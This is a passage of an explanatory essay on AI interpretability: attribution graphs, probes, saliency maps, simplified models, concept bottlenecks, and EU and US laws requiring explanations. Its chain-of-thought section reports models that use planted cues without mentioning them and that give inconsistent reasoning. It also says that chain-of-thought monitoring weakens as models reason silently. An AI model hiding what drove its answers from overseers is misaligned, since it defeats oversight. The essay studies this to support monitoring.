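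Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. The model answered "Austin" to a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it really uses the intermediate step. The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin, and nearly every prompt they examined had several such paths in parallel.

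Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They write that their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", which apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" to describe faithfully. Some of the failures came from the method. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22 percent, and the graphs don't show why attention heads move information from one token to another. A better method could succeed on more prompts, but nobody knows how many.

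The graphs are also less reliable for predicting what happens when someone changes the model. Ameisen and colleagues altered features in both the real model and the version the graph describes. One layer later, the effects in the two pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

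In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues proposed that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than the short algorithm that children learn in school. Individual neurons respond to patterns in the numbers, such as a range or a final digit, and each makes the answers that fit its pattern more likely. Together these heuristics narrow down the answer, so no single neuron has to identify it.

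Ameisen and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is around 92. Another combines the final digits 6 and 9 to give a final digit of 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same logic would predict 92. The explanation correctly predicts that only the final digit will change, but it doesn't always predict the new digit correctly.

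The general rule is short, but 2,931 features were prominent on two-digit addition in the 18-layer model. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a more compact description by studying how models represent numbers. A few directions represent a number's size and its position on cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100, much as a clock hand shows the hour. Adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles on each cycle. Keeping only these directions preserved much of the models' accuracy, so many of the separate rules may be parts of one method. Ameisen and colleagues note that this description is incomplete, because some important features respond to numbers that start with particular digits, which the cycles can't represent.

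Researchers had clearer success with a small network trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites the network as one that used a wave-based method researchers understood only in retrospect. Before they found the method, the network's weights could have looked as if they had no simpler description.

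### Behaviors that one direction controls

Some behaviors change when researchers alter a single direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary experiments on 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when the user first stated a harmful purpose. The researchers found that features for harm and refusal together kept certain attention heads from attending to the correct answer. Steering the model against one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent, restoring about 58 of the 67 lost answers.

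In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues found similar controls for personality traits. They identified directions for traits such as flattery and a tendency to make up facts, and adding one to a model's activations strengthened that trait. Another example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted a direction from one misaligned version of a model. Removing it from versions trained on other harmful data also greatly reduced their misalignment.

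An overseer can monitor or change such a direction without listing everything that feeds into it, as with the direction s in the scan example. But a short description of what a direction does may leave out what activates it. The refusal feature might explain why the model withheld an answer, but explaining why the model treated a particular sentence as harmful could involve thousands of other features.

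Adding a direction is also weaker evidence than removing it. Adding it strongly enough could produce a behavior through a route the model doesn't normally use. If the behavior disappears when researchers remove the direction, the model probably depended on it, unless the removal damaged something else. Researchers also tend to publish the directions they find, so the published ones don't show what share of behaviors have a direction.

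### How many inputs interact

Researchers can also measure complexity by how a model's output depends on combinations of words, without examining its internal parts. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) compared how two models classified the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small language model, rated it positive with 98.2 percent confidence, and a simpler network rated it negative with 97.6 percent confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" interacted positively, although "bad" is negative on its own. The simpler network had mostly learned negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

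Researchers measured interactions between words by applying integrated gradients twice, which shows how much one word affects another word's attribution. The method covers only pairs, and a 1,000-word document already has about half a million of them. Counting groups of every size gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities.

Kang and colleagues made this search practical in *SPEX* (2025) by assuming that only a few groups of words matter. Their program hides many sets of words, records how the output changes, and uses a method related to error-correcting codes to find the important groups. It works on inputs with about 1,000 parts and reconstructs language models' outputs up to 20 percent more faithfully than attributions to single words do. Butler and colleagues found in *ProxySPEX* (2025) that when a large group matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. They used this pattern to search with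 about a tenth as many runs of the model. These results suggest that many outputs depend on relatively few groups of words, at least when tested by hiding words.

The mean dimension, which gives the average size of the interacting groups, supports a similar conclusion for image classifiers. Testing every group would be impossible, but Owen proved that changing one feature at a time is enough. Let Δᵢ be the change in the output when feature i takes a random new value, and let σ² be the variance of the output. If the features are independent,

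mean dimension = (average Δ₁² + average Δ₂² + …) / 2σ²

When the output is the product of two features that are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, replacing one feature with a new random value changes the output by 2 half the time and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The average squared change is therefore 2 for each feature. The mean dimension is the sum of these averages divided by twice the output's variance. The variance is 1, so the mean dimension is (2 + 2) / 2, or 2. Hahn and colleagues report that Owen and Hoyt tried 13 input distributions and always found a mean dimension far below the number of inputs.

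Like the additive scan, whose mean dimension is 1, such a network can still have too many contributions to list.

### A few dictionary features or one probe

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The best single entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary could not fit even the training data, though one entry would have been enough if the dictionary had contained an entry for every concept in the model. A classifier using about 20 entries fitted the data and worked on similar requests, but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. An ordinary linear probe, which can use every activation in a layer, was nearly perfect even on those.

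The concept may be spread over many entries, or the dictionary may have lost part of it. To test the second possibility, the researchers trained a probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, which uses all the entries at once. This probe was also worse on unfamiliar requests, so the dictionary had lost useful information. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and found no consistent advantage for dictionary entries, even when training examples were scarce or mislabeled.

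A probe can therefore detect harmful intent with one direction in the model's activations, while detecting it with dictionary entries takes 20 or more of them. The entries may have an advantage because a person can read their descriptions and might notice that one responds to something irrelevant, such as swearing. The direction's name comes only from the labels people gave the probe's training examples, so a person can't tell from the name which cues the probe combines.

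### Are neurons readable after all?

Several studies from late 2026 cast doubt on how much superposition prevents people from reading single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reexamined InceptionV1, an image model that had provided some of the best-known evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the broader claim about neural networks as a working hypothesis. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of language models, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

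Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, though these contexts have little in common. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

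That figure suggests that a neuron's role in one decision is usually clear, even if its role across all decisions isn't. This is compatible with superposition, which works because unrelated features are rarely active together. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. An explanation of the model's answer could therefore be long even if every part of it is readable. Grouping the neurons by concept might shorten it, as with the three features for "digital".

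### The dispute over human-scale mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large networks are complex systems that will not reduce to mechanisms small enough for a person to grasp. They recommend studying higher-level representations instead of building explanations from individual components. Lindsey and colleagues found complexity even in simple answers, which supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that a complete explanation would be too large to grasp. But this complexity does not show that shorter descriptions are impossible, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's preferred approach depends on some behaviors having a compact description at a higher level.

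Many interpretability researchers reply that they don't need a complete explanation. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve other practical goals. By this definition, someone who can get a model to answer questions it had refused by changing one refusal feature has understood something about the model, even without knowing everything that activates the feature.

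Two leading research groups have moved toward such practical goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating the causes of misbehavior and monitoring models' activations.

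Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems, and a concern that reading models' written reasoning will catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. These are reasons to want useful tools soon, but they don't show whether a full decomposition is possible.

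Whether a partial explanation is enough depends on what an overseer needs to know. To show that a model used Texas as an intermediate step, researchers only had to find that step and change it. To show that nothing improper influenced a decision, an overseer would have to account for everything that did influence it. An attribution graph with a completeness of 0.70 can't do this, because an improper influence might be in the other 0.30. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their own method was very likely to miss important computations, so a search that found no problem would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

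## What short explanations miss, and the laws that ask for them

Few overseers see an attribution graph. A radiologist gets a heatmap, a chatbot's user gets a few paragraphs of reasoning, and a rejected borrower gets a letter with about four reasons. Software can produce any of these even when a decision has no short, faithful explanation, and the reader usually can't tell when this has happened. Researchers have therefore compared short explanations with the models' behavior, and often found that the explanations leave out what an overseer most needs to know.

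### Heatmaps and the models behind them

A saliency map should depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, layer by layer, starting from the output. A network with random weights can't recognize anything, so its map for a photograph of a bird should differ from the trained network's. In a second test, they compared the maps of networks trained on shuffled labels with those of normally trained networks.

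Both tests substantially changed the maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM, which marks the regions that raise a diagnosis's score in one of the network's last layers. Maps from Guided Backprop, which ignores negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, stayed the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a model. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores soon became unrelated to the original ones, but the bird's outline remained visible, so someone who looked only at the picture might have accepted it as an explanation.

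Passing the randomization test is weak evidence that a method is faithful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that random noise easily gets a good score, because any map that changes scores well. When they instead blurred the regions each method ranked highest and measured how the output changed, Guided Backprop did much better than the plain gradient. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the randomization test's results also depend on the task and the data.

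Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared eight methods on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. Guided Backprop passed their version of the randomization test, but every method failed at least one of their four criteria. When they compared the maps with outlines of collapsed lungs, the best method scored 0.224 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A network trained to draw such outlines scored 0.404. The average of the training outlines, which is the same for every patient, scored 0.142, matching or beating most of the methods.

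Radiologists also locate disease better than saliency maps do. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven methods and found that Grad-CAM was generally the best. The brightest point on its maps fell inside the correct area 29 percent less often than the point radiologists chose, and 66 percent less often for lung lesions. One model detected medical devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point was on the device in only 36 percent of cases.

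These comparisons measure whether a map matches the anatomy, not whether it shows what the model used. If a classifier combines faint cues from the whole chest, a faithful map would be diffuse and score badly, while an unfaithful map with one bright spot on the lesion would score well. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the saliency method caused a poor score.

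### Heatmaps as a warning of mistakes

A heatmap could still be useful if it looked wrong whenever the diagnosis was wrong. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested this with two networks trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It examined 303,768 decisions per network at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 percent of the networks' alarms were false.

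For each alarm, they measured how concentrated the heatmap was on the chest. They then calculated how well this measure separated correct alarms from false ones, and did the same for the model's confidence (how far its score was from the alarm threshold). The table gives the AUCs for one of the networks, a DenseNet-121.

| Hospital | Heatmap concentration | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
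| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

At the first two hospitals, the heatmap predicted errors no better than guessing. In Hanoi it was informative, but adding it to an error detector made the detector worse. The detector had learned to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error because alarms with such maps were slightly more likely to be false at the NIH, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be correct. Much of this reversal probably came from differences in which findings the network reported at each hospital. Across both networks and all sites, the data rule out an AUC gain of more than 0.011 from adding the heatmap to a detector calibrated at the NIH.

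For this DenseNet, the heatmap comes from the same numbers as the diagnosis. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the map satisfies

sum of the map's values = number of positions × (score for the diagnosis − a constant)

The map shows where the score came from, but it is not an independent check on whether the score is right. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence in the chest, just as a correct alarm does.

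Chapagai and colleagues tested only one way to summarize a heatmap and did not ask radiologists to use the maps. A person may notice things that the summary leaves out. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a false diagnosis of a collapsed lung in which four saliency methods all highlighted the chest tube.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the chest tube example, the reader already knows that tubes can mislead a model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user has no such suspicion. They planted shortcuts in training images of hands, knees and dogs. One was a hospital's tag, which they added to every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. Others were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding that shortcut to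 other images changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85 percent of the time.

When a tag was present, the saliency maps usually highlighted it. But the maps of models that did not rely on the tag often highlighted it too, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence of a shortcut. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it. Of the three planted shortcuts, the blur is most like the scanner effects and faint textures spread across X-rays.

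The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants saw a saliency map, others saw scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, and others saw the training images that most influenced its prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

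| Model and participants | No explanation | Saliency map | Concept scores | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model, no warning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model with a shortcut, no warning | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model with a shortcut, warning given | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

People who saw explanations but got no warning about possible shortcuts were more cautious about the defective model, but their median rating was neutral. The median fell to a rejection only when the researchers warned participants and gave them concept scores. Concept scores require someone to name the right concept in advance, which is impossible for a cue nobody has thought of. Not everyone accepts this result. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts.

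### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

Another way to explain a complicated model is to study a simpler version that makes almost the same predictions. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on small language models trained to close brackets. The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find the most recent unclosed bracket.

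The model finds it by comparing lists of numbers that represent the brackets. The researchers simplified the model by keeping only the few directions along which these lists varied most in the training data. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

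The directions that vary most are not always the ones that matter in a new situation. The simplified model kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer distinctions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows a similar loss in a small network. When researchers kept only two directions, the network still identified an easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on a hard one. It needed at least four directions to beat chance.

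Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues tested a version of their model that attended only to the bracket with the highest score. This simplified version matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. An overseer who studied only the simplified version would have overestimated how well the real model handles deep nesting.

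The same problem appeared in models trained to complete Java code. After the researchers simplified one component that helps to copy earlier words, the model's predictions matched the original's for 75 percent of repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61 percent in programming languages it had not been trained on. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, perhaps because those predictions rely on nearby text. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the problem is less severe when many local cues contribute to a prediction, so it may not affect all diffuse decisions equally. They studied small models and simplified only one component at a time, and simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger errors.

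An overseer can check a record of what the model did on familiar data. Explanations are more valuable for predicting what the model will do in cases nobody has tested, but an explanation that matches the model on familiar data may still fail in those cases. When the explanation is a simplified model, fitting it to a wider range of data might help, provided that someone knows which new situations to include.

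### A language model's account of its own answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether it is faithful, researchers ask a question twice, the second time with a cue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the change, and a faithful account should mention it. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists typical cues, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, or grading code that accepts only C. A second model then checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

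In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25 percent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now old, and later studies suggest that no single rate describes a model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 15 models and found that how often they stated a decision to use a cue depended on where the cue appeared. Twelve of them did so more often for an indirect cue in the user's message than for an explicit one in the output of a tool, such as a search program. This is a concern for AI agents, which get much of their information from tools.

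Reasoning can also become less relevant to the answer while still looking like reasoning. In an experiment in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a cue suggesting an answer changed a model's answer on 58 of 100 questions and sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer. That number also fell sharply on the 37 questions where the model would have given the suggested answer anyway. It hardly changed on the five where the model resisted the cue, but five cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

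Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. The models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did this less often, but none was entirely faithful.

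A model can leave a cause out of its explanation without intent to deceive. Training mostly rewards good answers and plausible text, and neither requires an accurate report of the model's internal calculations. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. It had instead combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. The model had learned to add and learned to describe addition from different patterns in its training data.

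Summarizing a diffuse decision may also cause an omission. Suppose many considerations add up to 50 points for answer A and 49 for answer B, and a cue adds 2 points to B. The model answers B, 51 to 50. A list of the five largest considerations in favor of B would be true but would leave out the cue that decided the answer.

A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model can't use a cue without it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports this pattern across eleven models. If a model has to calculate the answer from a cue and can't do so internally, it must write out the steps, where an overseer can see them. This protection weakens as models get better at solving problems without writing anything down.

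Training may also help. *CRoS* (2026) tests a reward for reasoning that affects the answer. In its examples, the trained model still adopts a wrong answer suggested by the prompt, but it mentions the suggestion, so an overseer could see what went wrong. A model trained with an earlier method does not mention the suggestion.

### What European law requires

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

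The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that a company could meet this requirement by telling the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

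Under the ruling, a complete account of a diffuse decision is too long to be acceptable, and a short list of features may not describe the procedure that was actually applied. The Court's suggestion of reporting what the model does with altered data avoids both problems, because such a report can be short and true even if the model is very complicated.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for hiring and credit, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful. Unlike the GDPR's provision on solely automated decisions, the right also applies when a human makes the final decision using the system's output, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains.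 The organization using the system must give the explanation. The right generally doesn't cover the patient with the flagged scan, because AI in medical devices falls under a different annex.

Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, though the date became less clear when the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed chapter III, sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Cobalt lists credit assessment among the uses affected. But Article 86 is in chapter IX, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026.

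Its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain. The rules that define which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, so a company might argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until they apply. Developers' duty to provide instructions that would help a system's users explain its output is also postponed.

### What US law requires

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, either in the notice of refusal or on request. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, doesn't allow a lender to say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered.

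The CFPB's commentary, the source of the usual limit of four reasons, lets lenders choose those reasons in different ways. A lender may compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed or for all applicants. When many factors are nearly equal, these methods can produce different lists for the same decision. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

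The CFPB changed Regulation B in 2026 but left these duties in place. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule took effect on 21 July with three main changes: it narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, and eliminated the effects test, which allowed challenges to policies that harm a protected group even without intent to discriminate. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the rule severely weakens the agency's enforcement of fair lending.

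A notice with four reasons can't reveal a proxy for race that is spread over thousands of features. Comparing refusal rates could reveal one, but the regulation no longer allows claims based on a difference in outcomes.

### A refusal with 2,000 reasons

Suppose a lender's model adds up points for 2,000 features and approves anyone with at least 600. An applicant gets 500. The lender compares the applicant's points on each feature with the average for applicants who scored 600, and finds that the applicant fell slightly short on all 2,000. The four largest shortfalls are 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 points. Together they account for 4 of the 100 missing points. The other 1,996 shortfalls average about 0.05 points each. If those 1,996 are equal, the effective number of contributions is about 1,150.

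The refusal notice lists high card balances, a short credit history, several recent loan applications and a recent change of address. All four reasons are true, and no other feature mattered more. The applicant spends two years improving all four until they match the average for people who barely passed. If nothing else changes, the new score is 504, and the lender refuses again.

Another applicant might have the same four largest shortfalls but score 597 because of strengths elsewhere. The same improvements would be enough to get this applicant approved. Both applicants would receive identical letters, although the advice is useful to only one.

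A partial reason can still help the first applicant, who would otherwise know only that the lender had refused. Serious mistakes in a credit file often have large effects, so they are likely to appear on a short list of reasons. If the lender had wrongly recorded a bankruptcy that lowered the applicant's score by 60 points, the bankruptcy would be the first reason in the letter, and the applicant could dispute it. The duty to give reasons also forces lenders to find out what affects their models' decisions, and some may discover faults before a customer complains.

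The benefit depends on the problem being large and confined to a few features. If the lender had mixed up two people's files, the mistake might lower the applicant's score by 0.1 points on each of 500 features, a total of 50 points, without appearing in the notice. The list of reasons can also create false hope, because most readers would reasonably assume that fixing the principal reasons for a refusal would make approval likely. The notice also doesn't show whether the model predicts defaults accurately, although evidence of accuracy would not tell the applicant what to change.

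Lenders could reduce the false hope by adding one sentence: "These reasons account for 4 of the 100 points you were missing, and correcting all four would not have changed our decision." This would be faithful and would follow the Court of Justice's suggestion about different data. For a neural network, common attribution scores can be no better than guessing, so the lender would need to rerun the model with the four features changed.

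A vocabulary that groups related features might also make the explanation more complete. If 700 of the features concern late payments and together account for 60 of the missing points, "late payments" would cover more of the decision than the four separate reasons do. The applicant would have a clearer idea of what to change, although no single late payment would have mattered much. But if the shortfalls are spread evenly over dozens of unrelated subjects, or depend on combinations of them, no short list of groups would cover most of the decision.

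## Building models whose decisions depend on fewer things

The lender could use a model with fewer features instead of trying to write a better letter about 2,000 of them. If five features predicted defaults as well as 2,000 do, the lender could state the whole calculation in one paragraph. Researchers have built such models for credit and criminal justice with little or no loss of accuracy. This is harder for images and language, where the methods often need much more computing power and some reintroduce hidden complexity.

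### The case against complicated models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organizations should make important decisions with models people can read, rather than try to explain models people can't read. A completely faithful explanation would compute the same thing as the model, so nobody would need the model. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

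Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. She compares it with a machine learning model with only three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two have similar error rates.

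People also make fewer mistakes when they use the short model. If 1 percent of entries are wrong, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 percent of forms with three entries.

COMPAS is an imperfect example, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. Her evidence from credit scoring is more relevant. In 2018, FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a complicated model of loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that the readable models performed as well as the others.

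### Why a simple model often exists

Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set and conjectures that a large, varied set probably contains a simple model. As evidence that these sets are often large, she notes that very different algorithms tend to reach similar accuracy on the same data.

The conjecture holds when the scan's ten thousand cues are near-copies of one another, since one cue works about as well as all of them. It fails when the cues are weak and independent, because a model then needs more than 6,000 cues to come within 0.01 of the AUC that all ten thousand reach. Many models come that close, since it hardly matters which cues they use, but none of them is short.

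A program may also struggle to find a simple model that does exist. CORELS, the program that produced the three rules, searches for the list of rules that minimizes

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list of rules would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to eliminate most of them. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

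A simple model can be as accurate as a complex one and still make different decisions. Two models that each judge 67 percent of people correctly could disagree about 66 percent of them, if they never misjudged the same person. The simple model therefore explains only its own decisions. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica overlooked this when it fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS might have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

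Rudin suggests that the law could forbid a complicated model when an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker rule would require organizations to report how accurate a readable model is on the same task, so that regulators could see how much accuracy the complexity adds.

### Images and prototypes

Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or income. A short rule about four pixels would be useless, so for images she recommends prototype networks, which compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might identify a sparrow because its head resembles one of these stored parts and its throat resembles another. The network chooses the species using a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from.

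A person can follow the final sum, but the network learns its own measure of similarity, which may be as complicated as the original model. With X-rays, for example, the prototype shows which patches matched, but not whether they matched because they show the same disease or because the same scanner produced them.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model bases its decision only on concepts that people have named. For example, a network might score an X-ray 0.9 for fluid around the lungs and 0.2 for an enlarged heart. A second, usually simpler model then makes the diagnosis from these scores alone. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and rerun the second step. To train both steps, developers need images labeled with the concepts and the diagnosis.

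The weakness of this design is leakage, in which concept scores carry extra information. Suppose the network gives fluid a score of 0.91 when the scan comes from one hospital and 0.93 when it comes from another. A doctor would read both as "fluid present", but the second model can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helps it predict that a person is male. Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy, and even accurate concept scores can leak.

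*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer y for someone who knows only whether each concept is present. The second is the uncertainty that remains once they also know the exact scores ĉ. If the scores add no information about y, the difference is zero.

Rounding each score to yes or no removes this channel. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), researchers used concepts chosen to be uninformative about the answer. A model using exact scores was still highly accurate, but one using rounded scores was right about half the time, as expected from guessing.

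With enough concepts, exact scores can pass on all the information in the network's internal values. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a network represents images with d numbers, roughly d random, meaningless concepts are enough to preserve its ability to separate the classes. This is because 1,024 different weighted sums of a DenseNet-121's 1,024 internal values, for example, are almost always enough to recover every value. A bottleneck with a thousand named concepts might therefore restrict the model very little. *Concept Flow Models* instead splits the decision into a tree of smaller ones, each with its own concepts, so it takes far more random concepts to preserve the network's ability to separate the classes.

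Developers can test for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the answer, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than guessing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this test and reports a design with no sign of leakage.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more each predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. The standard design scored 0.052 and two variants scored about 0.1. A fourth scored only 0.002 because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the answer from the image. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing models with such bypasses to use only their concepts can make them much less accurate.

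### Networks with mostly zero weights

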